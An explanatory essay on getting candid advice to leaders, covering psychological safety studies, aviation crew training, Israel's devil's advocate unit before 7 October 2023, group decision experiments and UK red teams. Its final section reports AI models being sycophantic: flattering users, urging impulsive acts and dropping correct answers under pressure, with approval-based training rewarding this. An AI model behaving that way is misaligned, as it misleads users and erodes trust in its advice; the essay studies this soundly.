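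In a November 2022 version of their paper, Castro and colleagues described a trial with over 1,000 teams and 7,000 employees. A 2025 revision used data on more than 500 teams and 4,300 employees. Either number makes the trial very large for this field. It is good evidence that an ordinary manager can make a team feel safer just by having a conversation. But people who feel safer won't necessarily tell the boss that a plan is bad, and the other improvements the researchers list are in how people perceived innovativeness and the quality of leadership.

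In 2016 Daniel Raemer and colleagues published a randomized trial testing whether a workshop on speaking up would change how anaesthetists responded to colleagues in a simulated operation. Half of the 71 participants, all practising anaesthetists in Boston, attended the workshop before the simulation, and the others attended it afterwards. During the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each did something that called for a challenge. The workshop made no significant difference to how participants responded to any of them. Asked what had held them back, participants mentioned uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and the repercussions they expected. They also said that getting a second opinion helped, which fits Asch's finding that having a single ally makes people more willing to disagree.

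A 2014 trial led by Maria Barzallo Salazar changed the senior person's behaviour instead. In a simulated operation, 55 medical students each assisted a surgeon who had either encouraged them to give their opinions or discouraged them from doing so. When the surgeon made an obvious mistake, 82 per cent of the encouraged students spoke up, compared with 30 per cent of the discouraged ones. The two trials differ in too many ways to compare fairly. Students may be easier to influence than experienced doctors, and part of the gap may come from the surgeon's discouraging remarks rather than the encouraging ones. But together the trials suggest that it's a mistake to train only the junior person.

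### Training captains as well as juniors

In December 1978 a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. It ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The first officer and the flight engineer had mentioned the fuel, but never forcefully enough to make the captain land. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed the captain for not responding to them. It also faulted the other two for failing either to grasp how serious the shortage was or to get their concern across. It recommended teaching "participative management" to captains and assertiveness to the rest of the crew.

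NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United began a full training course in 1981. The method became known as crew resource management. Captains learn to ask for doubts in the preflight briefing, explain their plans and respond to objections. Junior crew members learn to make each warning more direct if the last one had no effect. A first officer who has hinted that fuel is low without getting a response might get the captain's attention, say how many minutes of fuel are left, propose landing now and ask whether the captain agrees. Crews then practise together in a simulator and afterwards discuss how they worked as a team.

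This deals with several of the obstacles. The airline has supplied a polite way to contradict a superior, so the junior no longer has to invent one. Because every captain has taken the same course, a challenge looks like normal procedure and reveals little about either person's character, so a first officer who speaks up is less likely to get Joe's reputation.

It's harder to say how many lives the training has saved. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of it in 2001. Trainees generally liked it, learned from it and changed how they behaved, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether it had made flying safer. Accidents are so rare that even a large improvement is hard to detect, and aircraft, weather forecasts and air traffic control also improved over the same years. One striking anecdote comes from Al Haynes, the captain of a United jet that lost its hydraulic controls in 1989.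 He credited the training with helping his crew reach Sioux City, where 184 of the 296 people aboard survived.

In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues reported on a team-training programme for American veterans' hospitals, based on methods from aviation. Surgical mortality fell by 18 per cent at 74 hospitals that had trained their teams, and by 7 per cent at 34 that hadn't yet done so. This is encouraging, but the researchers didn't assign hospitals at random. The programme also included checklists and briefings, which may help by reminding people of a forgotten step, whether or not anybody finds it easier to disagree.

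### Whether a team can be too safe

The most basic criticism of this research is that it relies on what people say about themselves. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* covers 217 studies, all of which used self-reports rather than observing behaviour. Someone in a good mood may rate the team, the manager and the results generously, which makes all three look related.

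Self-reports have a particular weakness as evidence about candid advice. Members of a close group that has never had a serious disagreement might sincerely say that they can raise tough issues, value one another's skills and never hold mistakes against anyone. They would score well on Edmondson's seven items, although nobody has tested whether the group would tolerate a real objection. Edmondson knew that a close group isn't necessarily a safe one, and defined safety partly to separate the two. But questionnaire answers don't always show the difference, which is one reason the studies with outside observers deserve more weight.

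In a 2023 paper on the limits of psychological safety, Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli found that people did routine work worse at very high levels of safety than at moderate ones. The decline was weaker where people felt collectively accountable for results. A warehouse team that is comfortable trying a new way of packing every week, for example, may learn a lot but ship fewer boxes. People may also take less care over dull tasks if they know that nobody will hold a mistake against them.

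Edmondson, writing with Michaela Kerrissey in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, replied that critics often confuse safety with comfort. In her account, safety means people can be candid. It doesn't mean being nice, getting your way or escaping high standards, and a team needs both safety and high standards to do well. She had made part of this argument in 1999, when she wrote that safety didn't imply "a careless sense of permissiveness" and that learning behaviour takes time, which may not be worthwhile in a highly routine job.

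The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Edmondson would more or less predict the finding about accountability. But none of her seven items measures standards, so a team can score very high on safety and still be slack. If defenders reply that such a team was merely comfortable, it becomes difficult to find any evidence against the idea, which is also a problem with groupthink. The objection matters less for advisers, because deciding whether to invade a country or launch a shuttle isn't routine work, and an hour spent on a doubtful concern is a small loss compared with what is at stake.

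### From work teams to advisers of powerful people

No randomized experiment has tested these results on presidents and their advisers, so applying them there takes some guesswork. The 1999 survey items are also mainly about teammates, and a cabinet secretary might trust every colleague in the room but still be afraid to contradict the president.

Differences in power probably make people less willing to speak up. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, and found that feeling powerless was a key reason for withholding concerns, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* adds that the effect was much smaller when people saw their supervisor as open to input. A president has far more power than any adviser, even one who runs a department of thousands. Arthur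 Schlesinger kept quiet about the Bay of Pigs partly because he felt like a professor among generals. If the laboratory result carries over, a powerful principal has to do more than an ordinary manager to seem open, and a few words at the start of a meeting may not be enough.

Psychological safety is also a belief that can be false. Most of the researchers' advice assumes speaking up is safer than people think, which is probably true in many offices. It was less true for American intelligence officials in 2025, who had just seen two colleagues lose their jobs after an unwelcome assessment. Persuading these officials that they were safe would have misled them unless someone had first made them harder to fire.

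Psychological safety also does little to stop advisers with their own aims from slanting the evidence. A nurse who reports an error and the manager who hears about it both want the patient to live, but a general and a budget director may want different policies.

Senior advisers may stay silent more because speaking up seems futile than because they fear losing their jobs, since they can usually find another. They can tell when the principal has already decided. To show them that advice matters, a principal has to change a plan occasionally because of what an adviser said, and tell the other advisers why. Even then, a principal can hear every doubt and misjudge it, as the heavily flattered chief executives seem to have done.

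## Devil's advocates: Israel's intelligence unit and the experiments

A leader can assign someone to disagree instead of waiting for advisers to feel safe enough to do it. The Catholic Church did this in 1587, when it gave an official, nicknamed the devil's advocate, the job of arguing against candidates for sainthood. Pope John Paul II greatly reduced the role in 1983.

A devil's advocate is now anyone assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whatever they believe themselves. Israeli military intelligence has had a permanent one for about fifty years. In September 2023 its devil's advocate warned that Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, would soon start a confrontation. On 7 October Hamas led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people, and the attackers took about 250 hostages.

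### A unit that has to object

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise on Yom Kippur in October 1973. Aman, the army's intelligence directorate, had seen their troops massing, but it was convinced that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel. Israelis still call this kind of fixed assumption a *conceptzia*. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, recommended that someone regularly challenge Aman's assessments, and Aman set up a small review unit. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is a phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

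The unit can write papers against the conclusions of Aman's research division and send them straight to the head of Aman and other senior decision makers. It can also examine a danger that nobody else thinks likely. But it has no power to change the research division's assessment or put troops on alert.

INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a 2023 history of the unit by three Israeli authors who had access to Aman's internal documents. They describe several methods, from arguing the opposite case to something like academic peer review. With any of them, the unit often has trouble finding a clear claim to attack, because the researchers' arguments are vague or run together.

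The unit's purpose is to unsettle people, which makes it unpopular with the researchers it criticises. They may then leave it out of their discussions, which makes its next criticism less well informed. The authors recommend combining confrontation with dialogue. They also found that the unit is most effective when the head of Aman trusts the person running it, so it depends on the goodwill of an official whose organization it criticises. Kuperwasser's *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) describes a similar problem for intelligence officers in general, who need to be close enough to decision makers to be useful but distant enough to stay objective.

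Aman's chiefs have differed in how much they valued the unit, and one, Tamir Hayman, turned it into a civilian body. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, report that it had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, too few to test assessments of all the threats Israel faces.

### Four warnings in seven days

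Israeli media have reported on a letter that the unit's head, whom they do not name, wrote on 3 December 2023. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a report by Channel 12, he recalled circulating two notes, on 21 and 26 September. He also made his case in a speech at Aman's annual strategic assessment session on 26 September and at a weekly debate before its head, Major General Aharon Haliva, the next day.

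He was challenging the belief that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet. He argued that Hamas could see the strategic situation changing, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. He therefore expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon.

The officer wrote that his notes went to all the decision makers in the army and the political leadership. This is his own account, written two months after the attack, and circulating a note doesn't prove that anyone read it. But if the account of the weekly debate is right, at least Haliva heard the argument in person. In that case, the warning had passed three of the four steps, since an adviser had seen the problem, said so and reached people who could act.

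The published parts of the letter give no date, place or method of attack. Hanauer and Connell cite a Channel 12 headline quoting the officer as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", which is much less than an invasion by thousands of people.

Others gave warnings that year, some far more specific. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israeli Intelligence Predicted Hamas Attack, Netanyahu Ignored Warning* describes two letters to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu from the head of Aman's research division. Nordot (2024) carries a report by the Israeli broadcaster Kan about a document from Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. Hanauer and Connell describe warnings by the sentries who watched the Gaza border on camera and by a Unit 8200 sergeant known as V. V's warnings concerned "Jericho Wall", the Israeli name for a Hamas invasion plan that Israel had obtained more than a year earlier.

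| Warning in 2023 | Who received it | Content | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research chief's letters, March and July | Netanyahu | Israel's political crisis was encouraging Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas to take risks. | He apparently changed nothing. |
| Unit 8200 document, 19 September | The army's Gaza Division | Hamas planned to attack bases and communities and take up to 250 hostages. | Senior officers apparently ignored it. |
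| Devil's advocate, 21 to 27 September | Military and political leaders, by his account | Hamas would soon start a confrontation. | No known action followed. |
| Sergeant V's e-mail, late September or early October | The Gaza Division's intelligence chief and other senior officers | Hamas had practised Jericho Wall and could carry it out. | A senior officer said of V's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." |
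| Border sentries, over several months | Their superiors | People were studying the fence with maps and digging beside it, more and more often. | A commander threatened one sentry with a court martial for talking "nonsense". |

Netanyahu's office has disputed that the March and July letters warned of an attack from Gaza. The letters do seem to have been about Israel's enemies in general.

### Why the warnings changed nothing

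Israeli leaders mistakenly believed that Hamas didn't want a war and that it couldn't carry out a large attack. The devil's advocate challenged the first belief with arguments about diplomacy. Unit 8200, Sergeant V and the sentries had evidence of what Hamas was preparing to do. There is no sign that anyone combined those arguments with this evidence.

Each warning was therefore easier to dismiss. A general who accepted the devil's advocate's argument could still have expected a small raid, since according to Kan, the worst case the army was considering was a few dozen attackers entering at three points. And because everyone believed that Hamas wanted quiet, a general reading the Unit 8200 document could take the plan for a fantasy. The broad warning went to the country's leaders and the detailed one to a single division, so the people best placed to combine them may never have seen both.

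The army's own inquiries support much of this. According to DW, a key finding was that Israeli intelligence had vastly underestimated Hamas for many years. In November 2025 a panel under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reported on 25 inquiries after interviewing 80 officials. JNS quotes the panel's conclusion that the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert" if analysts had interpreted it properly. The panel blamed "a systemic and long-standing organizational failure", according to i24NEWS.

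The army's first inquiries did not cover how officers had handled Hamas's attack plans since 2018. That same month, the chief of staff appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to lead an investigation into this, according to The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas attack*.

Political priorities mattered too. Hanauer and Connell report that senior officials ranked Iran, Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank above Hamas and moved intelligence resources away from Gaza. Stein (2024) argues that explanations of the surprise should include leaders' worldviews and the priorities that follow from them, as well as psychology and organizational faults. If leaders had already decided that Gaza was a lower priority, taking the devil's advocate seriously would have meant changing policy as well as the intelligence assessment.

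On the night before the attack, Israeli intelligence learned that several dozen Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Three generals did most of the assessment, according to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Haliva was informed but did not take part, and nobody briefed the commander of the air force. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told Aman to look at its information again without assuming that Hamas didn't want a war. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request by a senior leader for an alternative analysis of Gaza. The devil's advocate had offered one to Halevi, or at least to his colleagues, ten days earlier. Even on the night before the attack, such an analysis could have saved lives. The commander of one of the first battalions to respond later said that one hour's warning would have been enough for him to prepare.

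### Whether the job weakened the warning

A warning from someone whose job is to disagree may be easy to discount. Suppose the head of Aman thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that Hamas will attack in the coming weeks. An ordinary analyst warns before half of all attacks but in only one quiet period in fifty. If that analyst sends a warning, the head of Aman should raise the estimate to about 34 per cent. A devil's advocate would have challenged the assessment anyway, so the challenge alone should leave the estimate at 2 per cent. Only the facts and arguments in the challenge could raise it.

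The written history of the unit comes close to accepting this. It judges the unit by whether the unit makes researchers compete over how to interpret the evidence, not by whether its assessments turn out to be right. This is a fair standard for people who have to argue the less likely side and will therefore often be wrong. But it also gives a busy general some excuse for reading their notes as an intellectual exercise.

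There is no public evidence that anyone dismissed the warnings of September 2023 for this reason. Sergeant V and the sentries had no duty to disagree, and their superiors dismissed their warnings too, sometimes with contempt. Most of them were junior, and many of the sentries were young women, whose reports Hanauer and Connell think Aman undervalued. But low rank can't explain why the research chief's letters had so little effect, and the leaders seem to have been able to ignore a warning from almost anyone.

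However, because every warning failed, the case can't show whether being the devil's advocate put him at a further disadvantage. It would help to know how often the unit had predicted trouble in Gaza before, and what its readers wrote in reply. If it had sent similar notes every autumn, Haliva had some reason to dismiss this one. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a bigger staff would have persuaded leaders unwilling to change their minds. They may be right, though a bigger staff might have had time to find the Unit 8200 document and attach it to the note.

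### Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

Experiments can separate the effect of having a devil's advocate from the effect of what the advocate argues. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students recommend a strategy for a company. Some groups talked until they agreed. In others, half the members drew up a plan and the other half criticised it as devil's advocates. A third set used a method called dialectical inquiry, in which the second half produced a rival plan based on opposite assumptions.

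Both kinds of organised conflict produced better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again. A principal who introduces a devil's advocate will therefore probably hear complaints, even if the method works.

In 1990, Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of the experiments on these methods. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than giving people an expert's recommendation that nobody criticised. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was weaker.

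These studies compared a devil's advocate with no organised disagreement. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues set a harder test by comparing a devil's advocate with someone who really disagreed. Participants heard the same arguments in either case, but sometimes they knew that the person making them had been told to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking. In a related experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for what they already believed.

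Nemeth's team also tried a devil's advocate who was known to believe the position she had been assigned, and even she had less effect than a dissenter with no assigned role. Since the arguments were the same, the label itself seems to have made the difference. The Israeli officer also apparently believed what he wrote, so this result is the best experimental reason to suspect that his job hurt his case. It may also help explain why George Ball's colleagues so easily tolerated his opposition to the Vietnam War once they had made him their devil's advocate. People might likewise give less weight to an AI system's objections if it had been told to object.

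Nemeth measured what people thought, which may not affect what a group decides. A 2002 experiment by Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey came closer to real decisions. The researchers studied 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies, in groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option at the start, while in others one member disagreed. The researchers had some groups of each kind use devil's advocacy. The groups could then choose more information to read before making a final decision.

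People in this position usually pick information that supports the option they already favour. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy did, partly because groups that disagreed were less confident and so had more reason to look at the other side. A devil's advocate can recite objections without making anyone less confident, because everyone knows that all three members still agree.

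### Hidden profiles

The tasks in these experiments had no correct answer, so the researchers had to judge decisions by other means. A hidden profile, by contrast, is a group task with a correct answer that members can find only by pooling facts that each of them alone knows.

Suppose three managers at the furniture company are choosing a new head of the warehouse from candidates A, B and C. All three know the same strengths of A and B and the same two weaknesses of C. Each also knows one weakness of A, one weakness of B and two strengths of C that the others don't. The table counts a strength as +1 and a weakness as −1.

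| Candidate | Logistics manager knows | Finance manager knows | IT manager knows | All three know together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 − 1 = **2** | 3 − 1 = **2** | 3 − 1 = **2** | 3 − 3 = **0** |
| B | 2 − 1 = **1** | 2 − 1 = **1** | 2 − 1 = **1** | 2 − 3 = **−1** |
| C | 2 − 2 = **0** | 2 − 2 = **0** | 2 − 2 = **0** | 6 − 2 = **4** |

Each manager arrives thinking that A is the best and C the worst. If they begin by saying whom they prefer, they will find they agree and hire A within a minute. Nobody has flattered anyone or hidden a doubt. A secret ballot would produce the same result, and so would a team whose members felt completely safe speaking up. They would choose C only if they talked long enough to combine all their facts.

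Groups are bad at pooling facts that are spread among their members. Garold Stasser and William Titus first demonstrated this in 1985, as Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues recount in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006). When every member had all the facts, 83 per cent of groups chose the best option, compared with 18 per cent when the facts were spread out. Part of the reason is that groups often negotiate over preferences without going through the facts. When they do discuss facts, they mostly repeat the ones everyone already knows or the ones that support the speaker's preferred option.

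Stasser and Titus expected groups that disagreed at the start to do better, but only 12 per cent of them found the answer, compared with 24 per cent of the groups designed to agree. Later studies were more encouraging, but they were hard to interpret. The more varied a group's opinions are, the more likely it is that somebody already has the right answer. Disagreement might then look useful only because that member persuaded the others.

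### When nobody starts with the right answer

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues designed their 2006 experiment to separate these explanations. Groups of three students had to choose a long-distance pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good qualities and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad. But each student initially saw only three good and three bad qualities for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others.

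The students studied their facts for 25 minutes, said which candidate they preferred, and handed in their notes. The experimenters used these preferences to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed, so all the disagreement was sincere. They told every group that its members had different information and that one candidate was clearly the best. For comparison, the members of 19 other groups received all the facts at the start. The experimenters could use the results of 135 groups.

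| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 12 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 19 | 100% |

So disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong. Asch had found something similar with his lines, where an ally who gave a different wrong answer still made it easier for people to resist the majority. Videos of the discussions in the 2006 experiment suggest why. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts instead of 54 per cent. Their members had to explain their preferences to one another, which brought up more facts about the candidate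 nobody had wanted. In one of the groups that agreed, the members found they all had the same favourite and stopped without mentioning any facts.

Groups in which one member disagreed with the other two chose correctly about 43 per cent of the time, as did groups in which all three disagreed with one another. A single real dissenter therefore seems to do as much good as disagreement among all members, so a principal may not need more than one.

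The benefit of disagreement when nobody was right is less secure than it looks in the table. If one more of the 28 groups that agreed had found the best candidate, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. Disagreement saved groups from a shared mistake that made them do much worse than chance, but their 26 per cent success rate was hardly better than the 25 per cent they would achieve by picking one of the four names at random. Having a member who was right helped a good deal more, though even then 38 per cent of groups chose the wrong candidate.

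### Fitting the results together

In these experiments, devil's advocacy does better than consensus or an unchallenged expert but worse than sincere disagreement, so how effective it looks depends on what it is compared with. The studies also measure different outcomes. Schweiger's team assessed recommendations, Nemeth's counted thoughts, and the 2002 experiment tracked what people chose to read. The 2006 experiment counted correct answers but had no devil's advocates. None of them shows directly that a sincere dissenter leads a group to more correct decisions than an assigned devil's advocate, although the 2002 results make that plausible.

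It is also uncertain why devil's advocacy helps. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that the technique gives structure to a discussion, and the structure may account for some of the benefit. When half a group has to write down a plan and the other half has to review it, they may catch mistakes even if nobody disagrees.

The hidden profile suggests that an assigned critic could be most useful by drawing out what each member knows. If the furniture company's director tells the IT manager to argue against candidate A, the manager can recite the one weakness he knows, and the others will probably outvote him. If he instead has everyone, himself included, list all they have heard about each candidate, good and bad, all the missing facts come out, whether or not the others believe he opposes candidate A.

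Sincere dissent is better than an assigned critic's, but a principal cannot order it. The principal can look for it by collecting everyone's preference in writing before the meeting, as the experimenters did in 2006. Anyone who disagrees should make the case, without the title of devil's advocate. If everyone really does agree, an assigned critic is the next best thing.

### Red teams

A red team tests a plan or an assessment by attacking it, often by playing the enemy, which can produce evidence as well as objections. Hanauer and Connell suggest that Aman, which already had Jericho Wall, could have war-gamed the plan to find out whether Hamas was able to carry it out. If a general's own officers, playing Hamas, got through the fence in such an exercise, he would find that harder to dismiss than a devil's advocate's opinion.

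Hanauer and Connell cite a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that American intelligence reports using structured techniques like this covered a broader range of outcomes, though that does not necessarily make them more accurate.

Britain has been considering red teams for civil emergencies. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), that the mild swine flu of 2009 had given the country's governments a false sense of security. Officials had expert groups to challenge their risk assessments, but some of these groups had narrow instructions. Members of one behavioural science group had little say in what they examined.

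The inquiry recommended that the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland regularly use red teams to challenge the evidence, policies and advice on major emergencies. The teams would come from outside government and the civil service. Outsiders are less likely to share an institution's assumptions, and they needn't fear for their careers when they ask awkward questions. Each team would include people who know the subject and people who don't but are good at critical thinking. Ministers would hear the team's views directly, so officials could not settle everything among themselves first.

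In January 2025 the UK Government agreed that red teams were effective, but mostly promised to strengthen its internal ones. The defence ministry already ran a network of red teams across departments, and a new training programme was teaching civil servants to challenge assumptions. The government also promised eight standing groups of outside experts, with independent chairs and the freedom to set their own agendas, to challenge its assessment of national risks. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* called ministers non-committal on external red teams, which seems fair. The expert groups meet part of the inquiry's complaint, but the inquiry had said that plans and advice needed to be challenged too, not just risk assessments.

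The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (July 2025) set out a timetable for red teaming. Officials would try it in autumn 2025 as part of a review of the country's ability to respond to emergencies, and a broader service led by the Government Office for Science was due in autumn 2026. The Cabinet Office and the departments responsible for each risk would call on the service "on a case by case basis". This gives a department some control over whether anyone challenges its plans, and a department that is confident in a bad plan has little reason to ask for a challenge.

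Scotland has moved slowly too. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Scottish Government was still working with the UK government to develop its red teams. It had meanwhile held workshops with academics and others on subjects such as misinformation and the needs of disabled people in emergencies.

A separate British scheme comes closer to what the inquiry wanted. The UK government refused to create an independent statutory body to assess its preparations, but said it would set up expert panels, with chairs from outside government, to start work in April 2026. The panels are to examine the plans for each of the most serious risks in turn, so no department has to invite them. They will read documents and interview officials. Unless security prevents it, the government will publish each panel's conclusions and what it has done about them.

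## AI systems as advisers

People now ask AI systems many questions that they would once have put to a colleague or a friend. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

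Sycophancy is researchers' term for an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that makes its answers less accurate. A sycophantic model is much like a yes-man, except that it can advise millions of people at once.

### The testers who thought something was off

Advice also failed inside the company. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

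The testers had partly noticed the problem, and their comments reached the decision-makers, who gave more weight to the numbers. Like the testers, Roger Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern before the *Challenger* launch. But OpenAI's numbers had a flaw that NASA's did not, because the company treated approval as a sign that training had gone well after training the model partly to win approval. It had begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and similar ratings were among the measures it used to judge such trials.

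Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither includes how many testers were uneasy or how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. If testers feel uneasy about every update, overruling them was less careless than it looks. OpenAI has since promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user metrics look good.

### How approval turns into agreement

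Companies usually train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers. In preference training, which comes next, people compare pairs of answers and the company adjusts the model to produce the kind they prefer. Like the boss in Prendergast's model, the people rating the answers can't check the truth and so reward whatever looks right.

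Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this stage makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user wrongly believes that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol. Before preference training, the model agrees 30 per cent of the time and corrects the user 70 per cent of the time. When people compare the two answers, 60 per cent prefer the agreeable one, which makes the odds in its favour 1.5 to 1. In a simplified version of the standard formula, training changes the model's odds of agreeing as follows, where β measures how hard the training pushes towards preferred answers:

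odds of agreeing = (0.3 / 0.7) × 1.5^β

The model agrees 39 per cent of the time when β is 1, 49 per cent when β is 2 and 76 per cent when β is 5. At 5, it agrees more often than the raters themselves preferred agreement, so a mild bias among raters can become a strong one in the model. The same training has less effect on a model that is already confident of the facts. If the model had agreed only 1 per cent of the time before training, it would agree only 7 per cent of the time at β = 5.

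Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreeing just enough to stop agreement from rising. In the example, the model would still agree 30 per cent of the time. The remedy therefore does not remove the sycophancy the model had already learned, which may be most of its sycophancy.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose developers had published a version from every stage of training. The table gives the three models' average score on each test.

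| What the test measures | After learning to predict text | After imitating examples | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Echoing the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flattering or sparing the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increases came when the models learned to imitate examples. Yang and colleagues also found that, for every model, the four datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy consisted of examples to imitate.

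These were small models, and none was trained on OpenAI's thumbs-up signal. Developers also often use existing models to write the examples, so a new model could pick up sycophancy that an older one learned from preference training. The GPT-4o case still suggests that rewarding approval can do a lot of damage, but a company that stopped rewarding it would probably still have a fairly sycophantic model.

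### What agreeable advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) assigned flattery at random to ordinary people asking about quarrels, which nobody had done with the surveyed chief executives.

Researchers compared 11 leading AI models with people and found that the models approved of users' actions and plans 49 per cent more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

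Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI system. Half got a system that endorsed their actions, and half got one that didn't. Those who talked to the agreeable system rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

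In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery affected them just as much. Many participants described the sycophantic systems as "objective" or "fair". A chief executive may suspect that a subordinate who praises him wants something, but users seem less suspicious of a machine. Flattery also had more effect on people who thought its source was objective.

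These experiments compared an AI system that approved with one that disapproved, so some of the difference may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. They also measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, not whether they later made up with anyone.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. Instructions told one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement and made two others mildly and strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer to factual questions, the version told to be accurate was right 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the version with no special instructions and 8.7 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one.

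Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 use one to improve their e-mails. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But the version they used had no significant effect on how often they changed their opinions or on the quality of their final e-mails. Each study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed modest effects.

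The strongly sycophantic version also got no better ratings than the ordinary one, so flattery beyond a certain point may gain a company nothing. But a company that chose among these versions by user ratings would still reject the accurate one.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Newer models are still often sycophantic, but instructions can reduce this a lot. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in 390 conversations designed to tempt them into sycophancy. Failure rates ranged from 26.2 per cent (Grok 4.6) to 64.4 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash). An instruction to prioritize accuracy cut Gemini's rate to 7.4 per cent and GPT-6-Astra's from 27.4 to 3.1 per cent.

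The same instruction made all eight models worse at giving users credit they deserved. In 110 conversations where the user had earned some validation, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent and GPT-6-Astra's from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent. Candid advice includes telling someone that a good plan is good. A model that finds fault with everything is no more informative than one that praises everything. Similarly, a general learns little from the mere fact that a devil's advocate has objected, because a devil's advocate is assigned to object.

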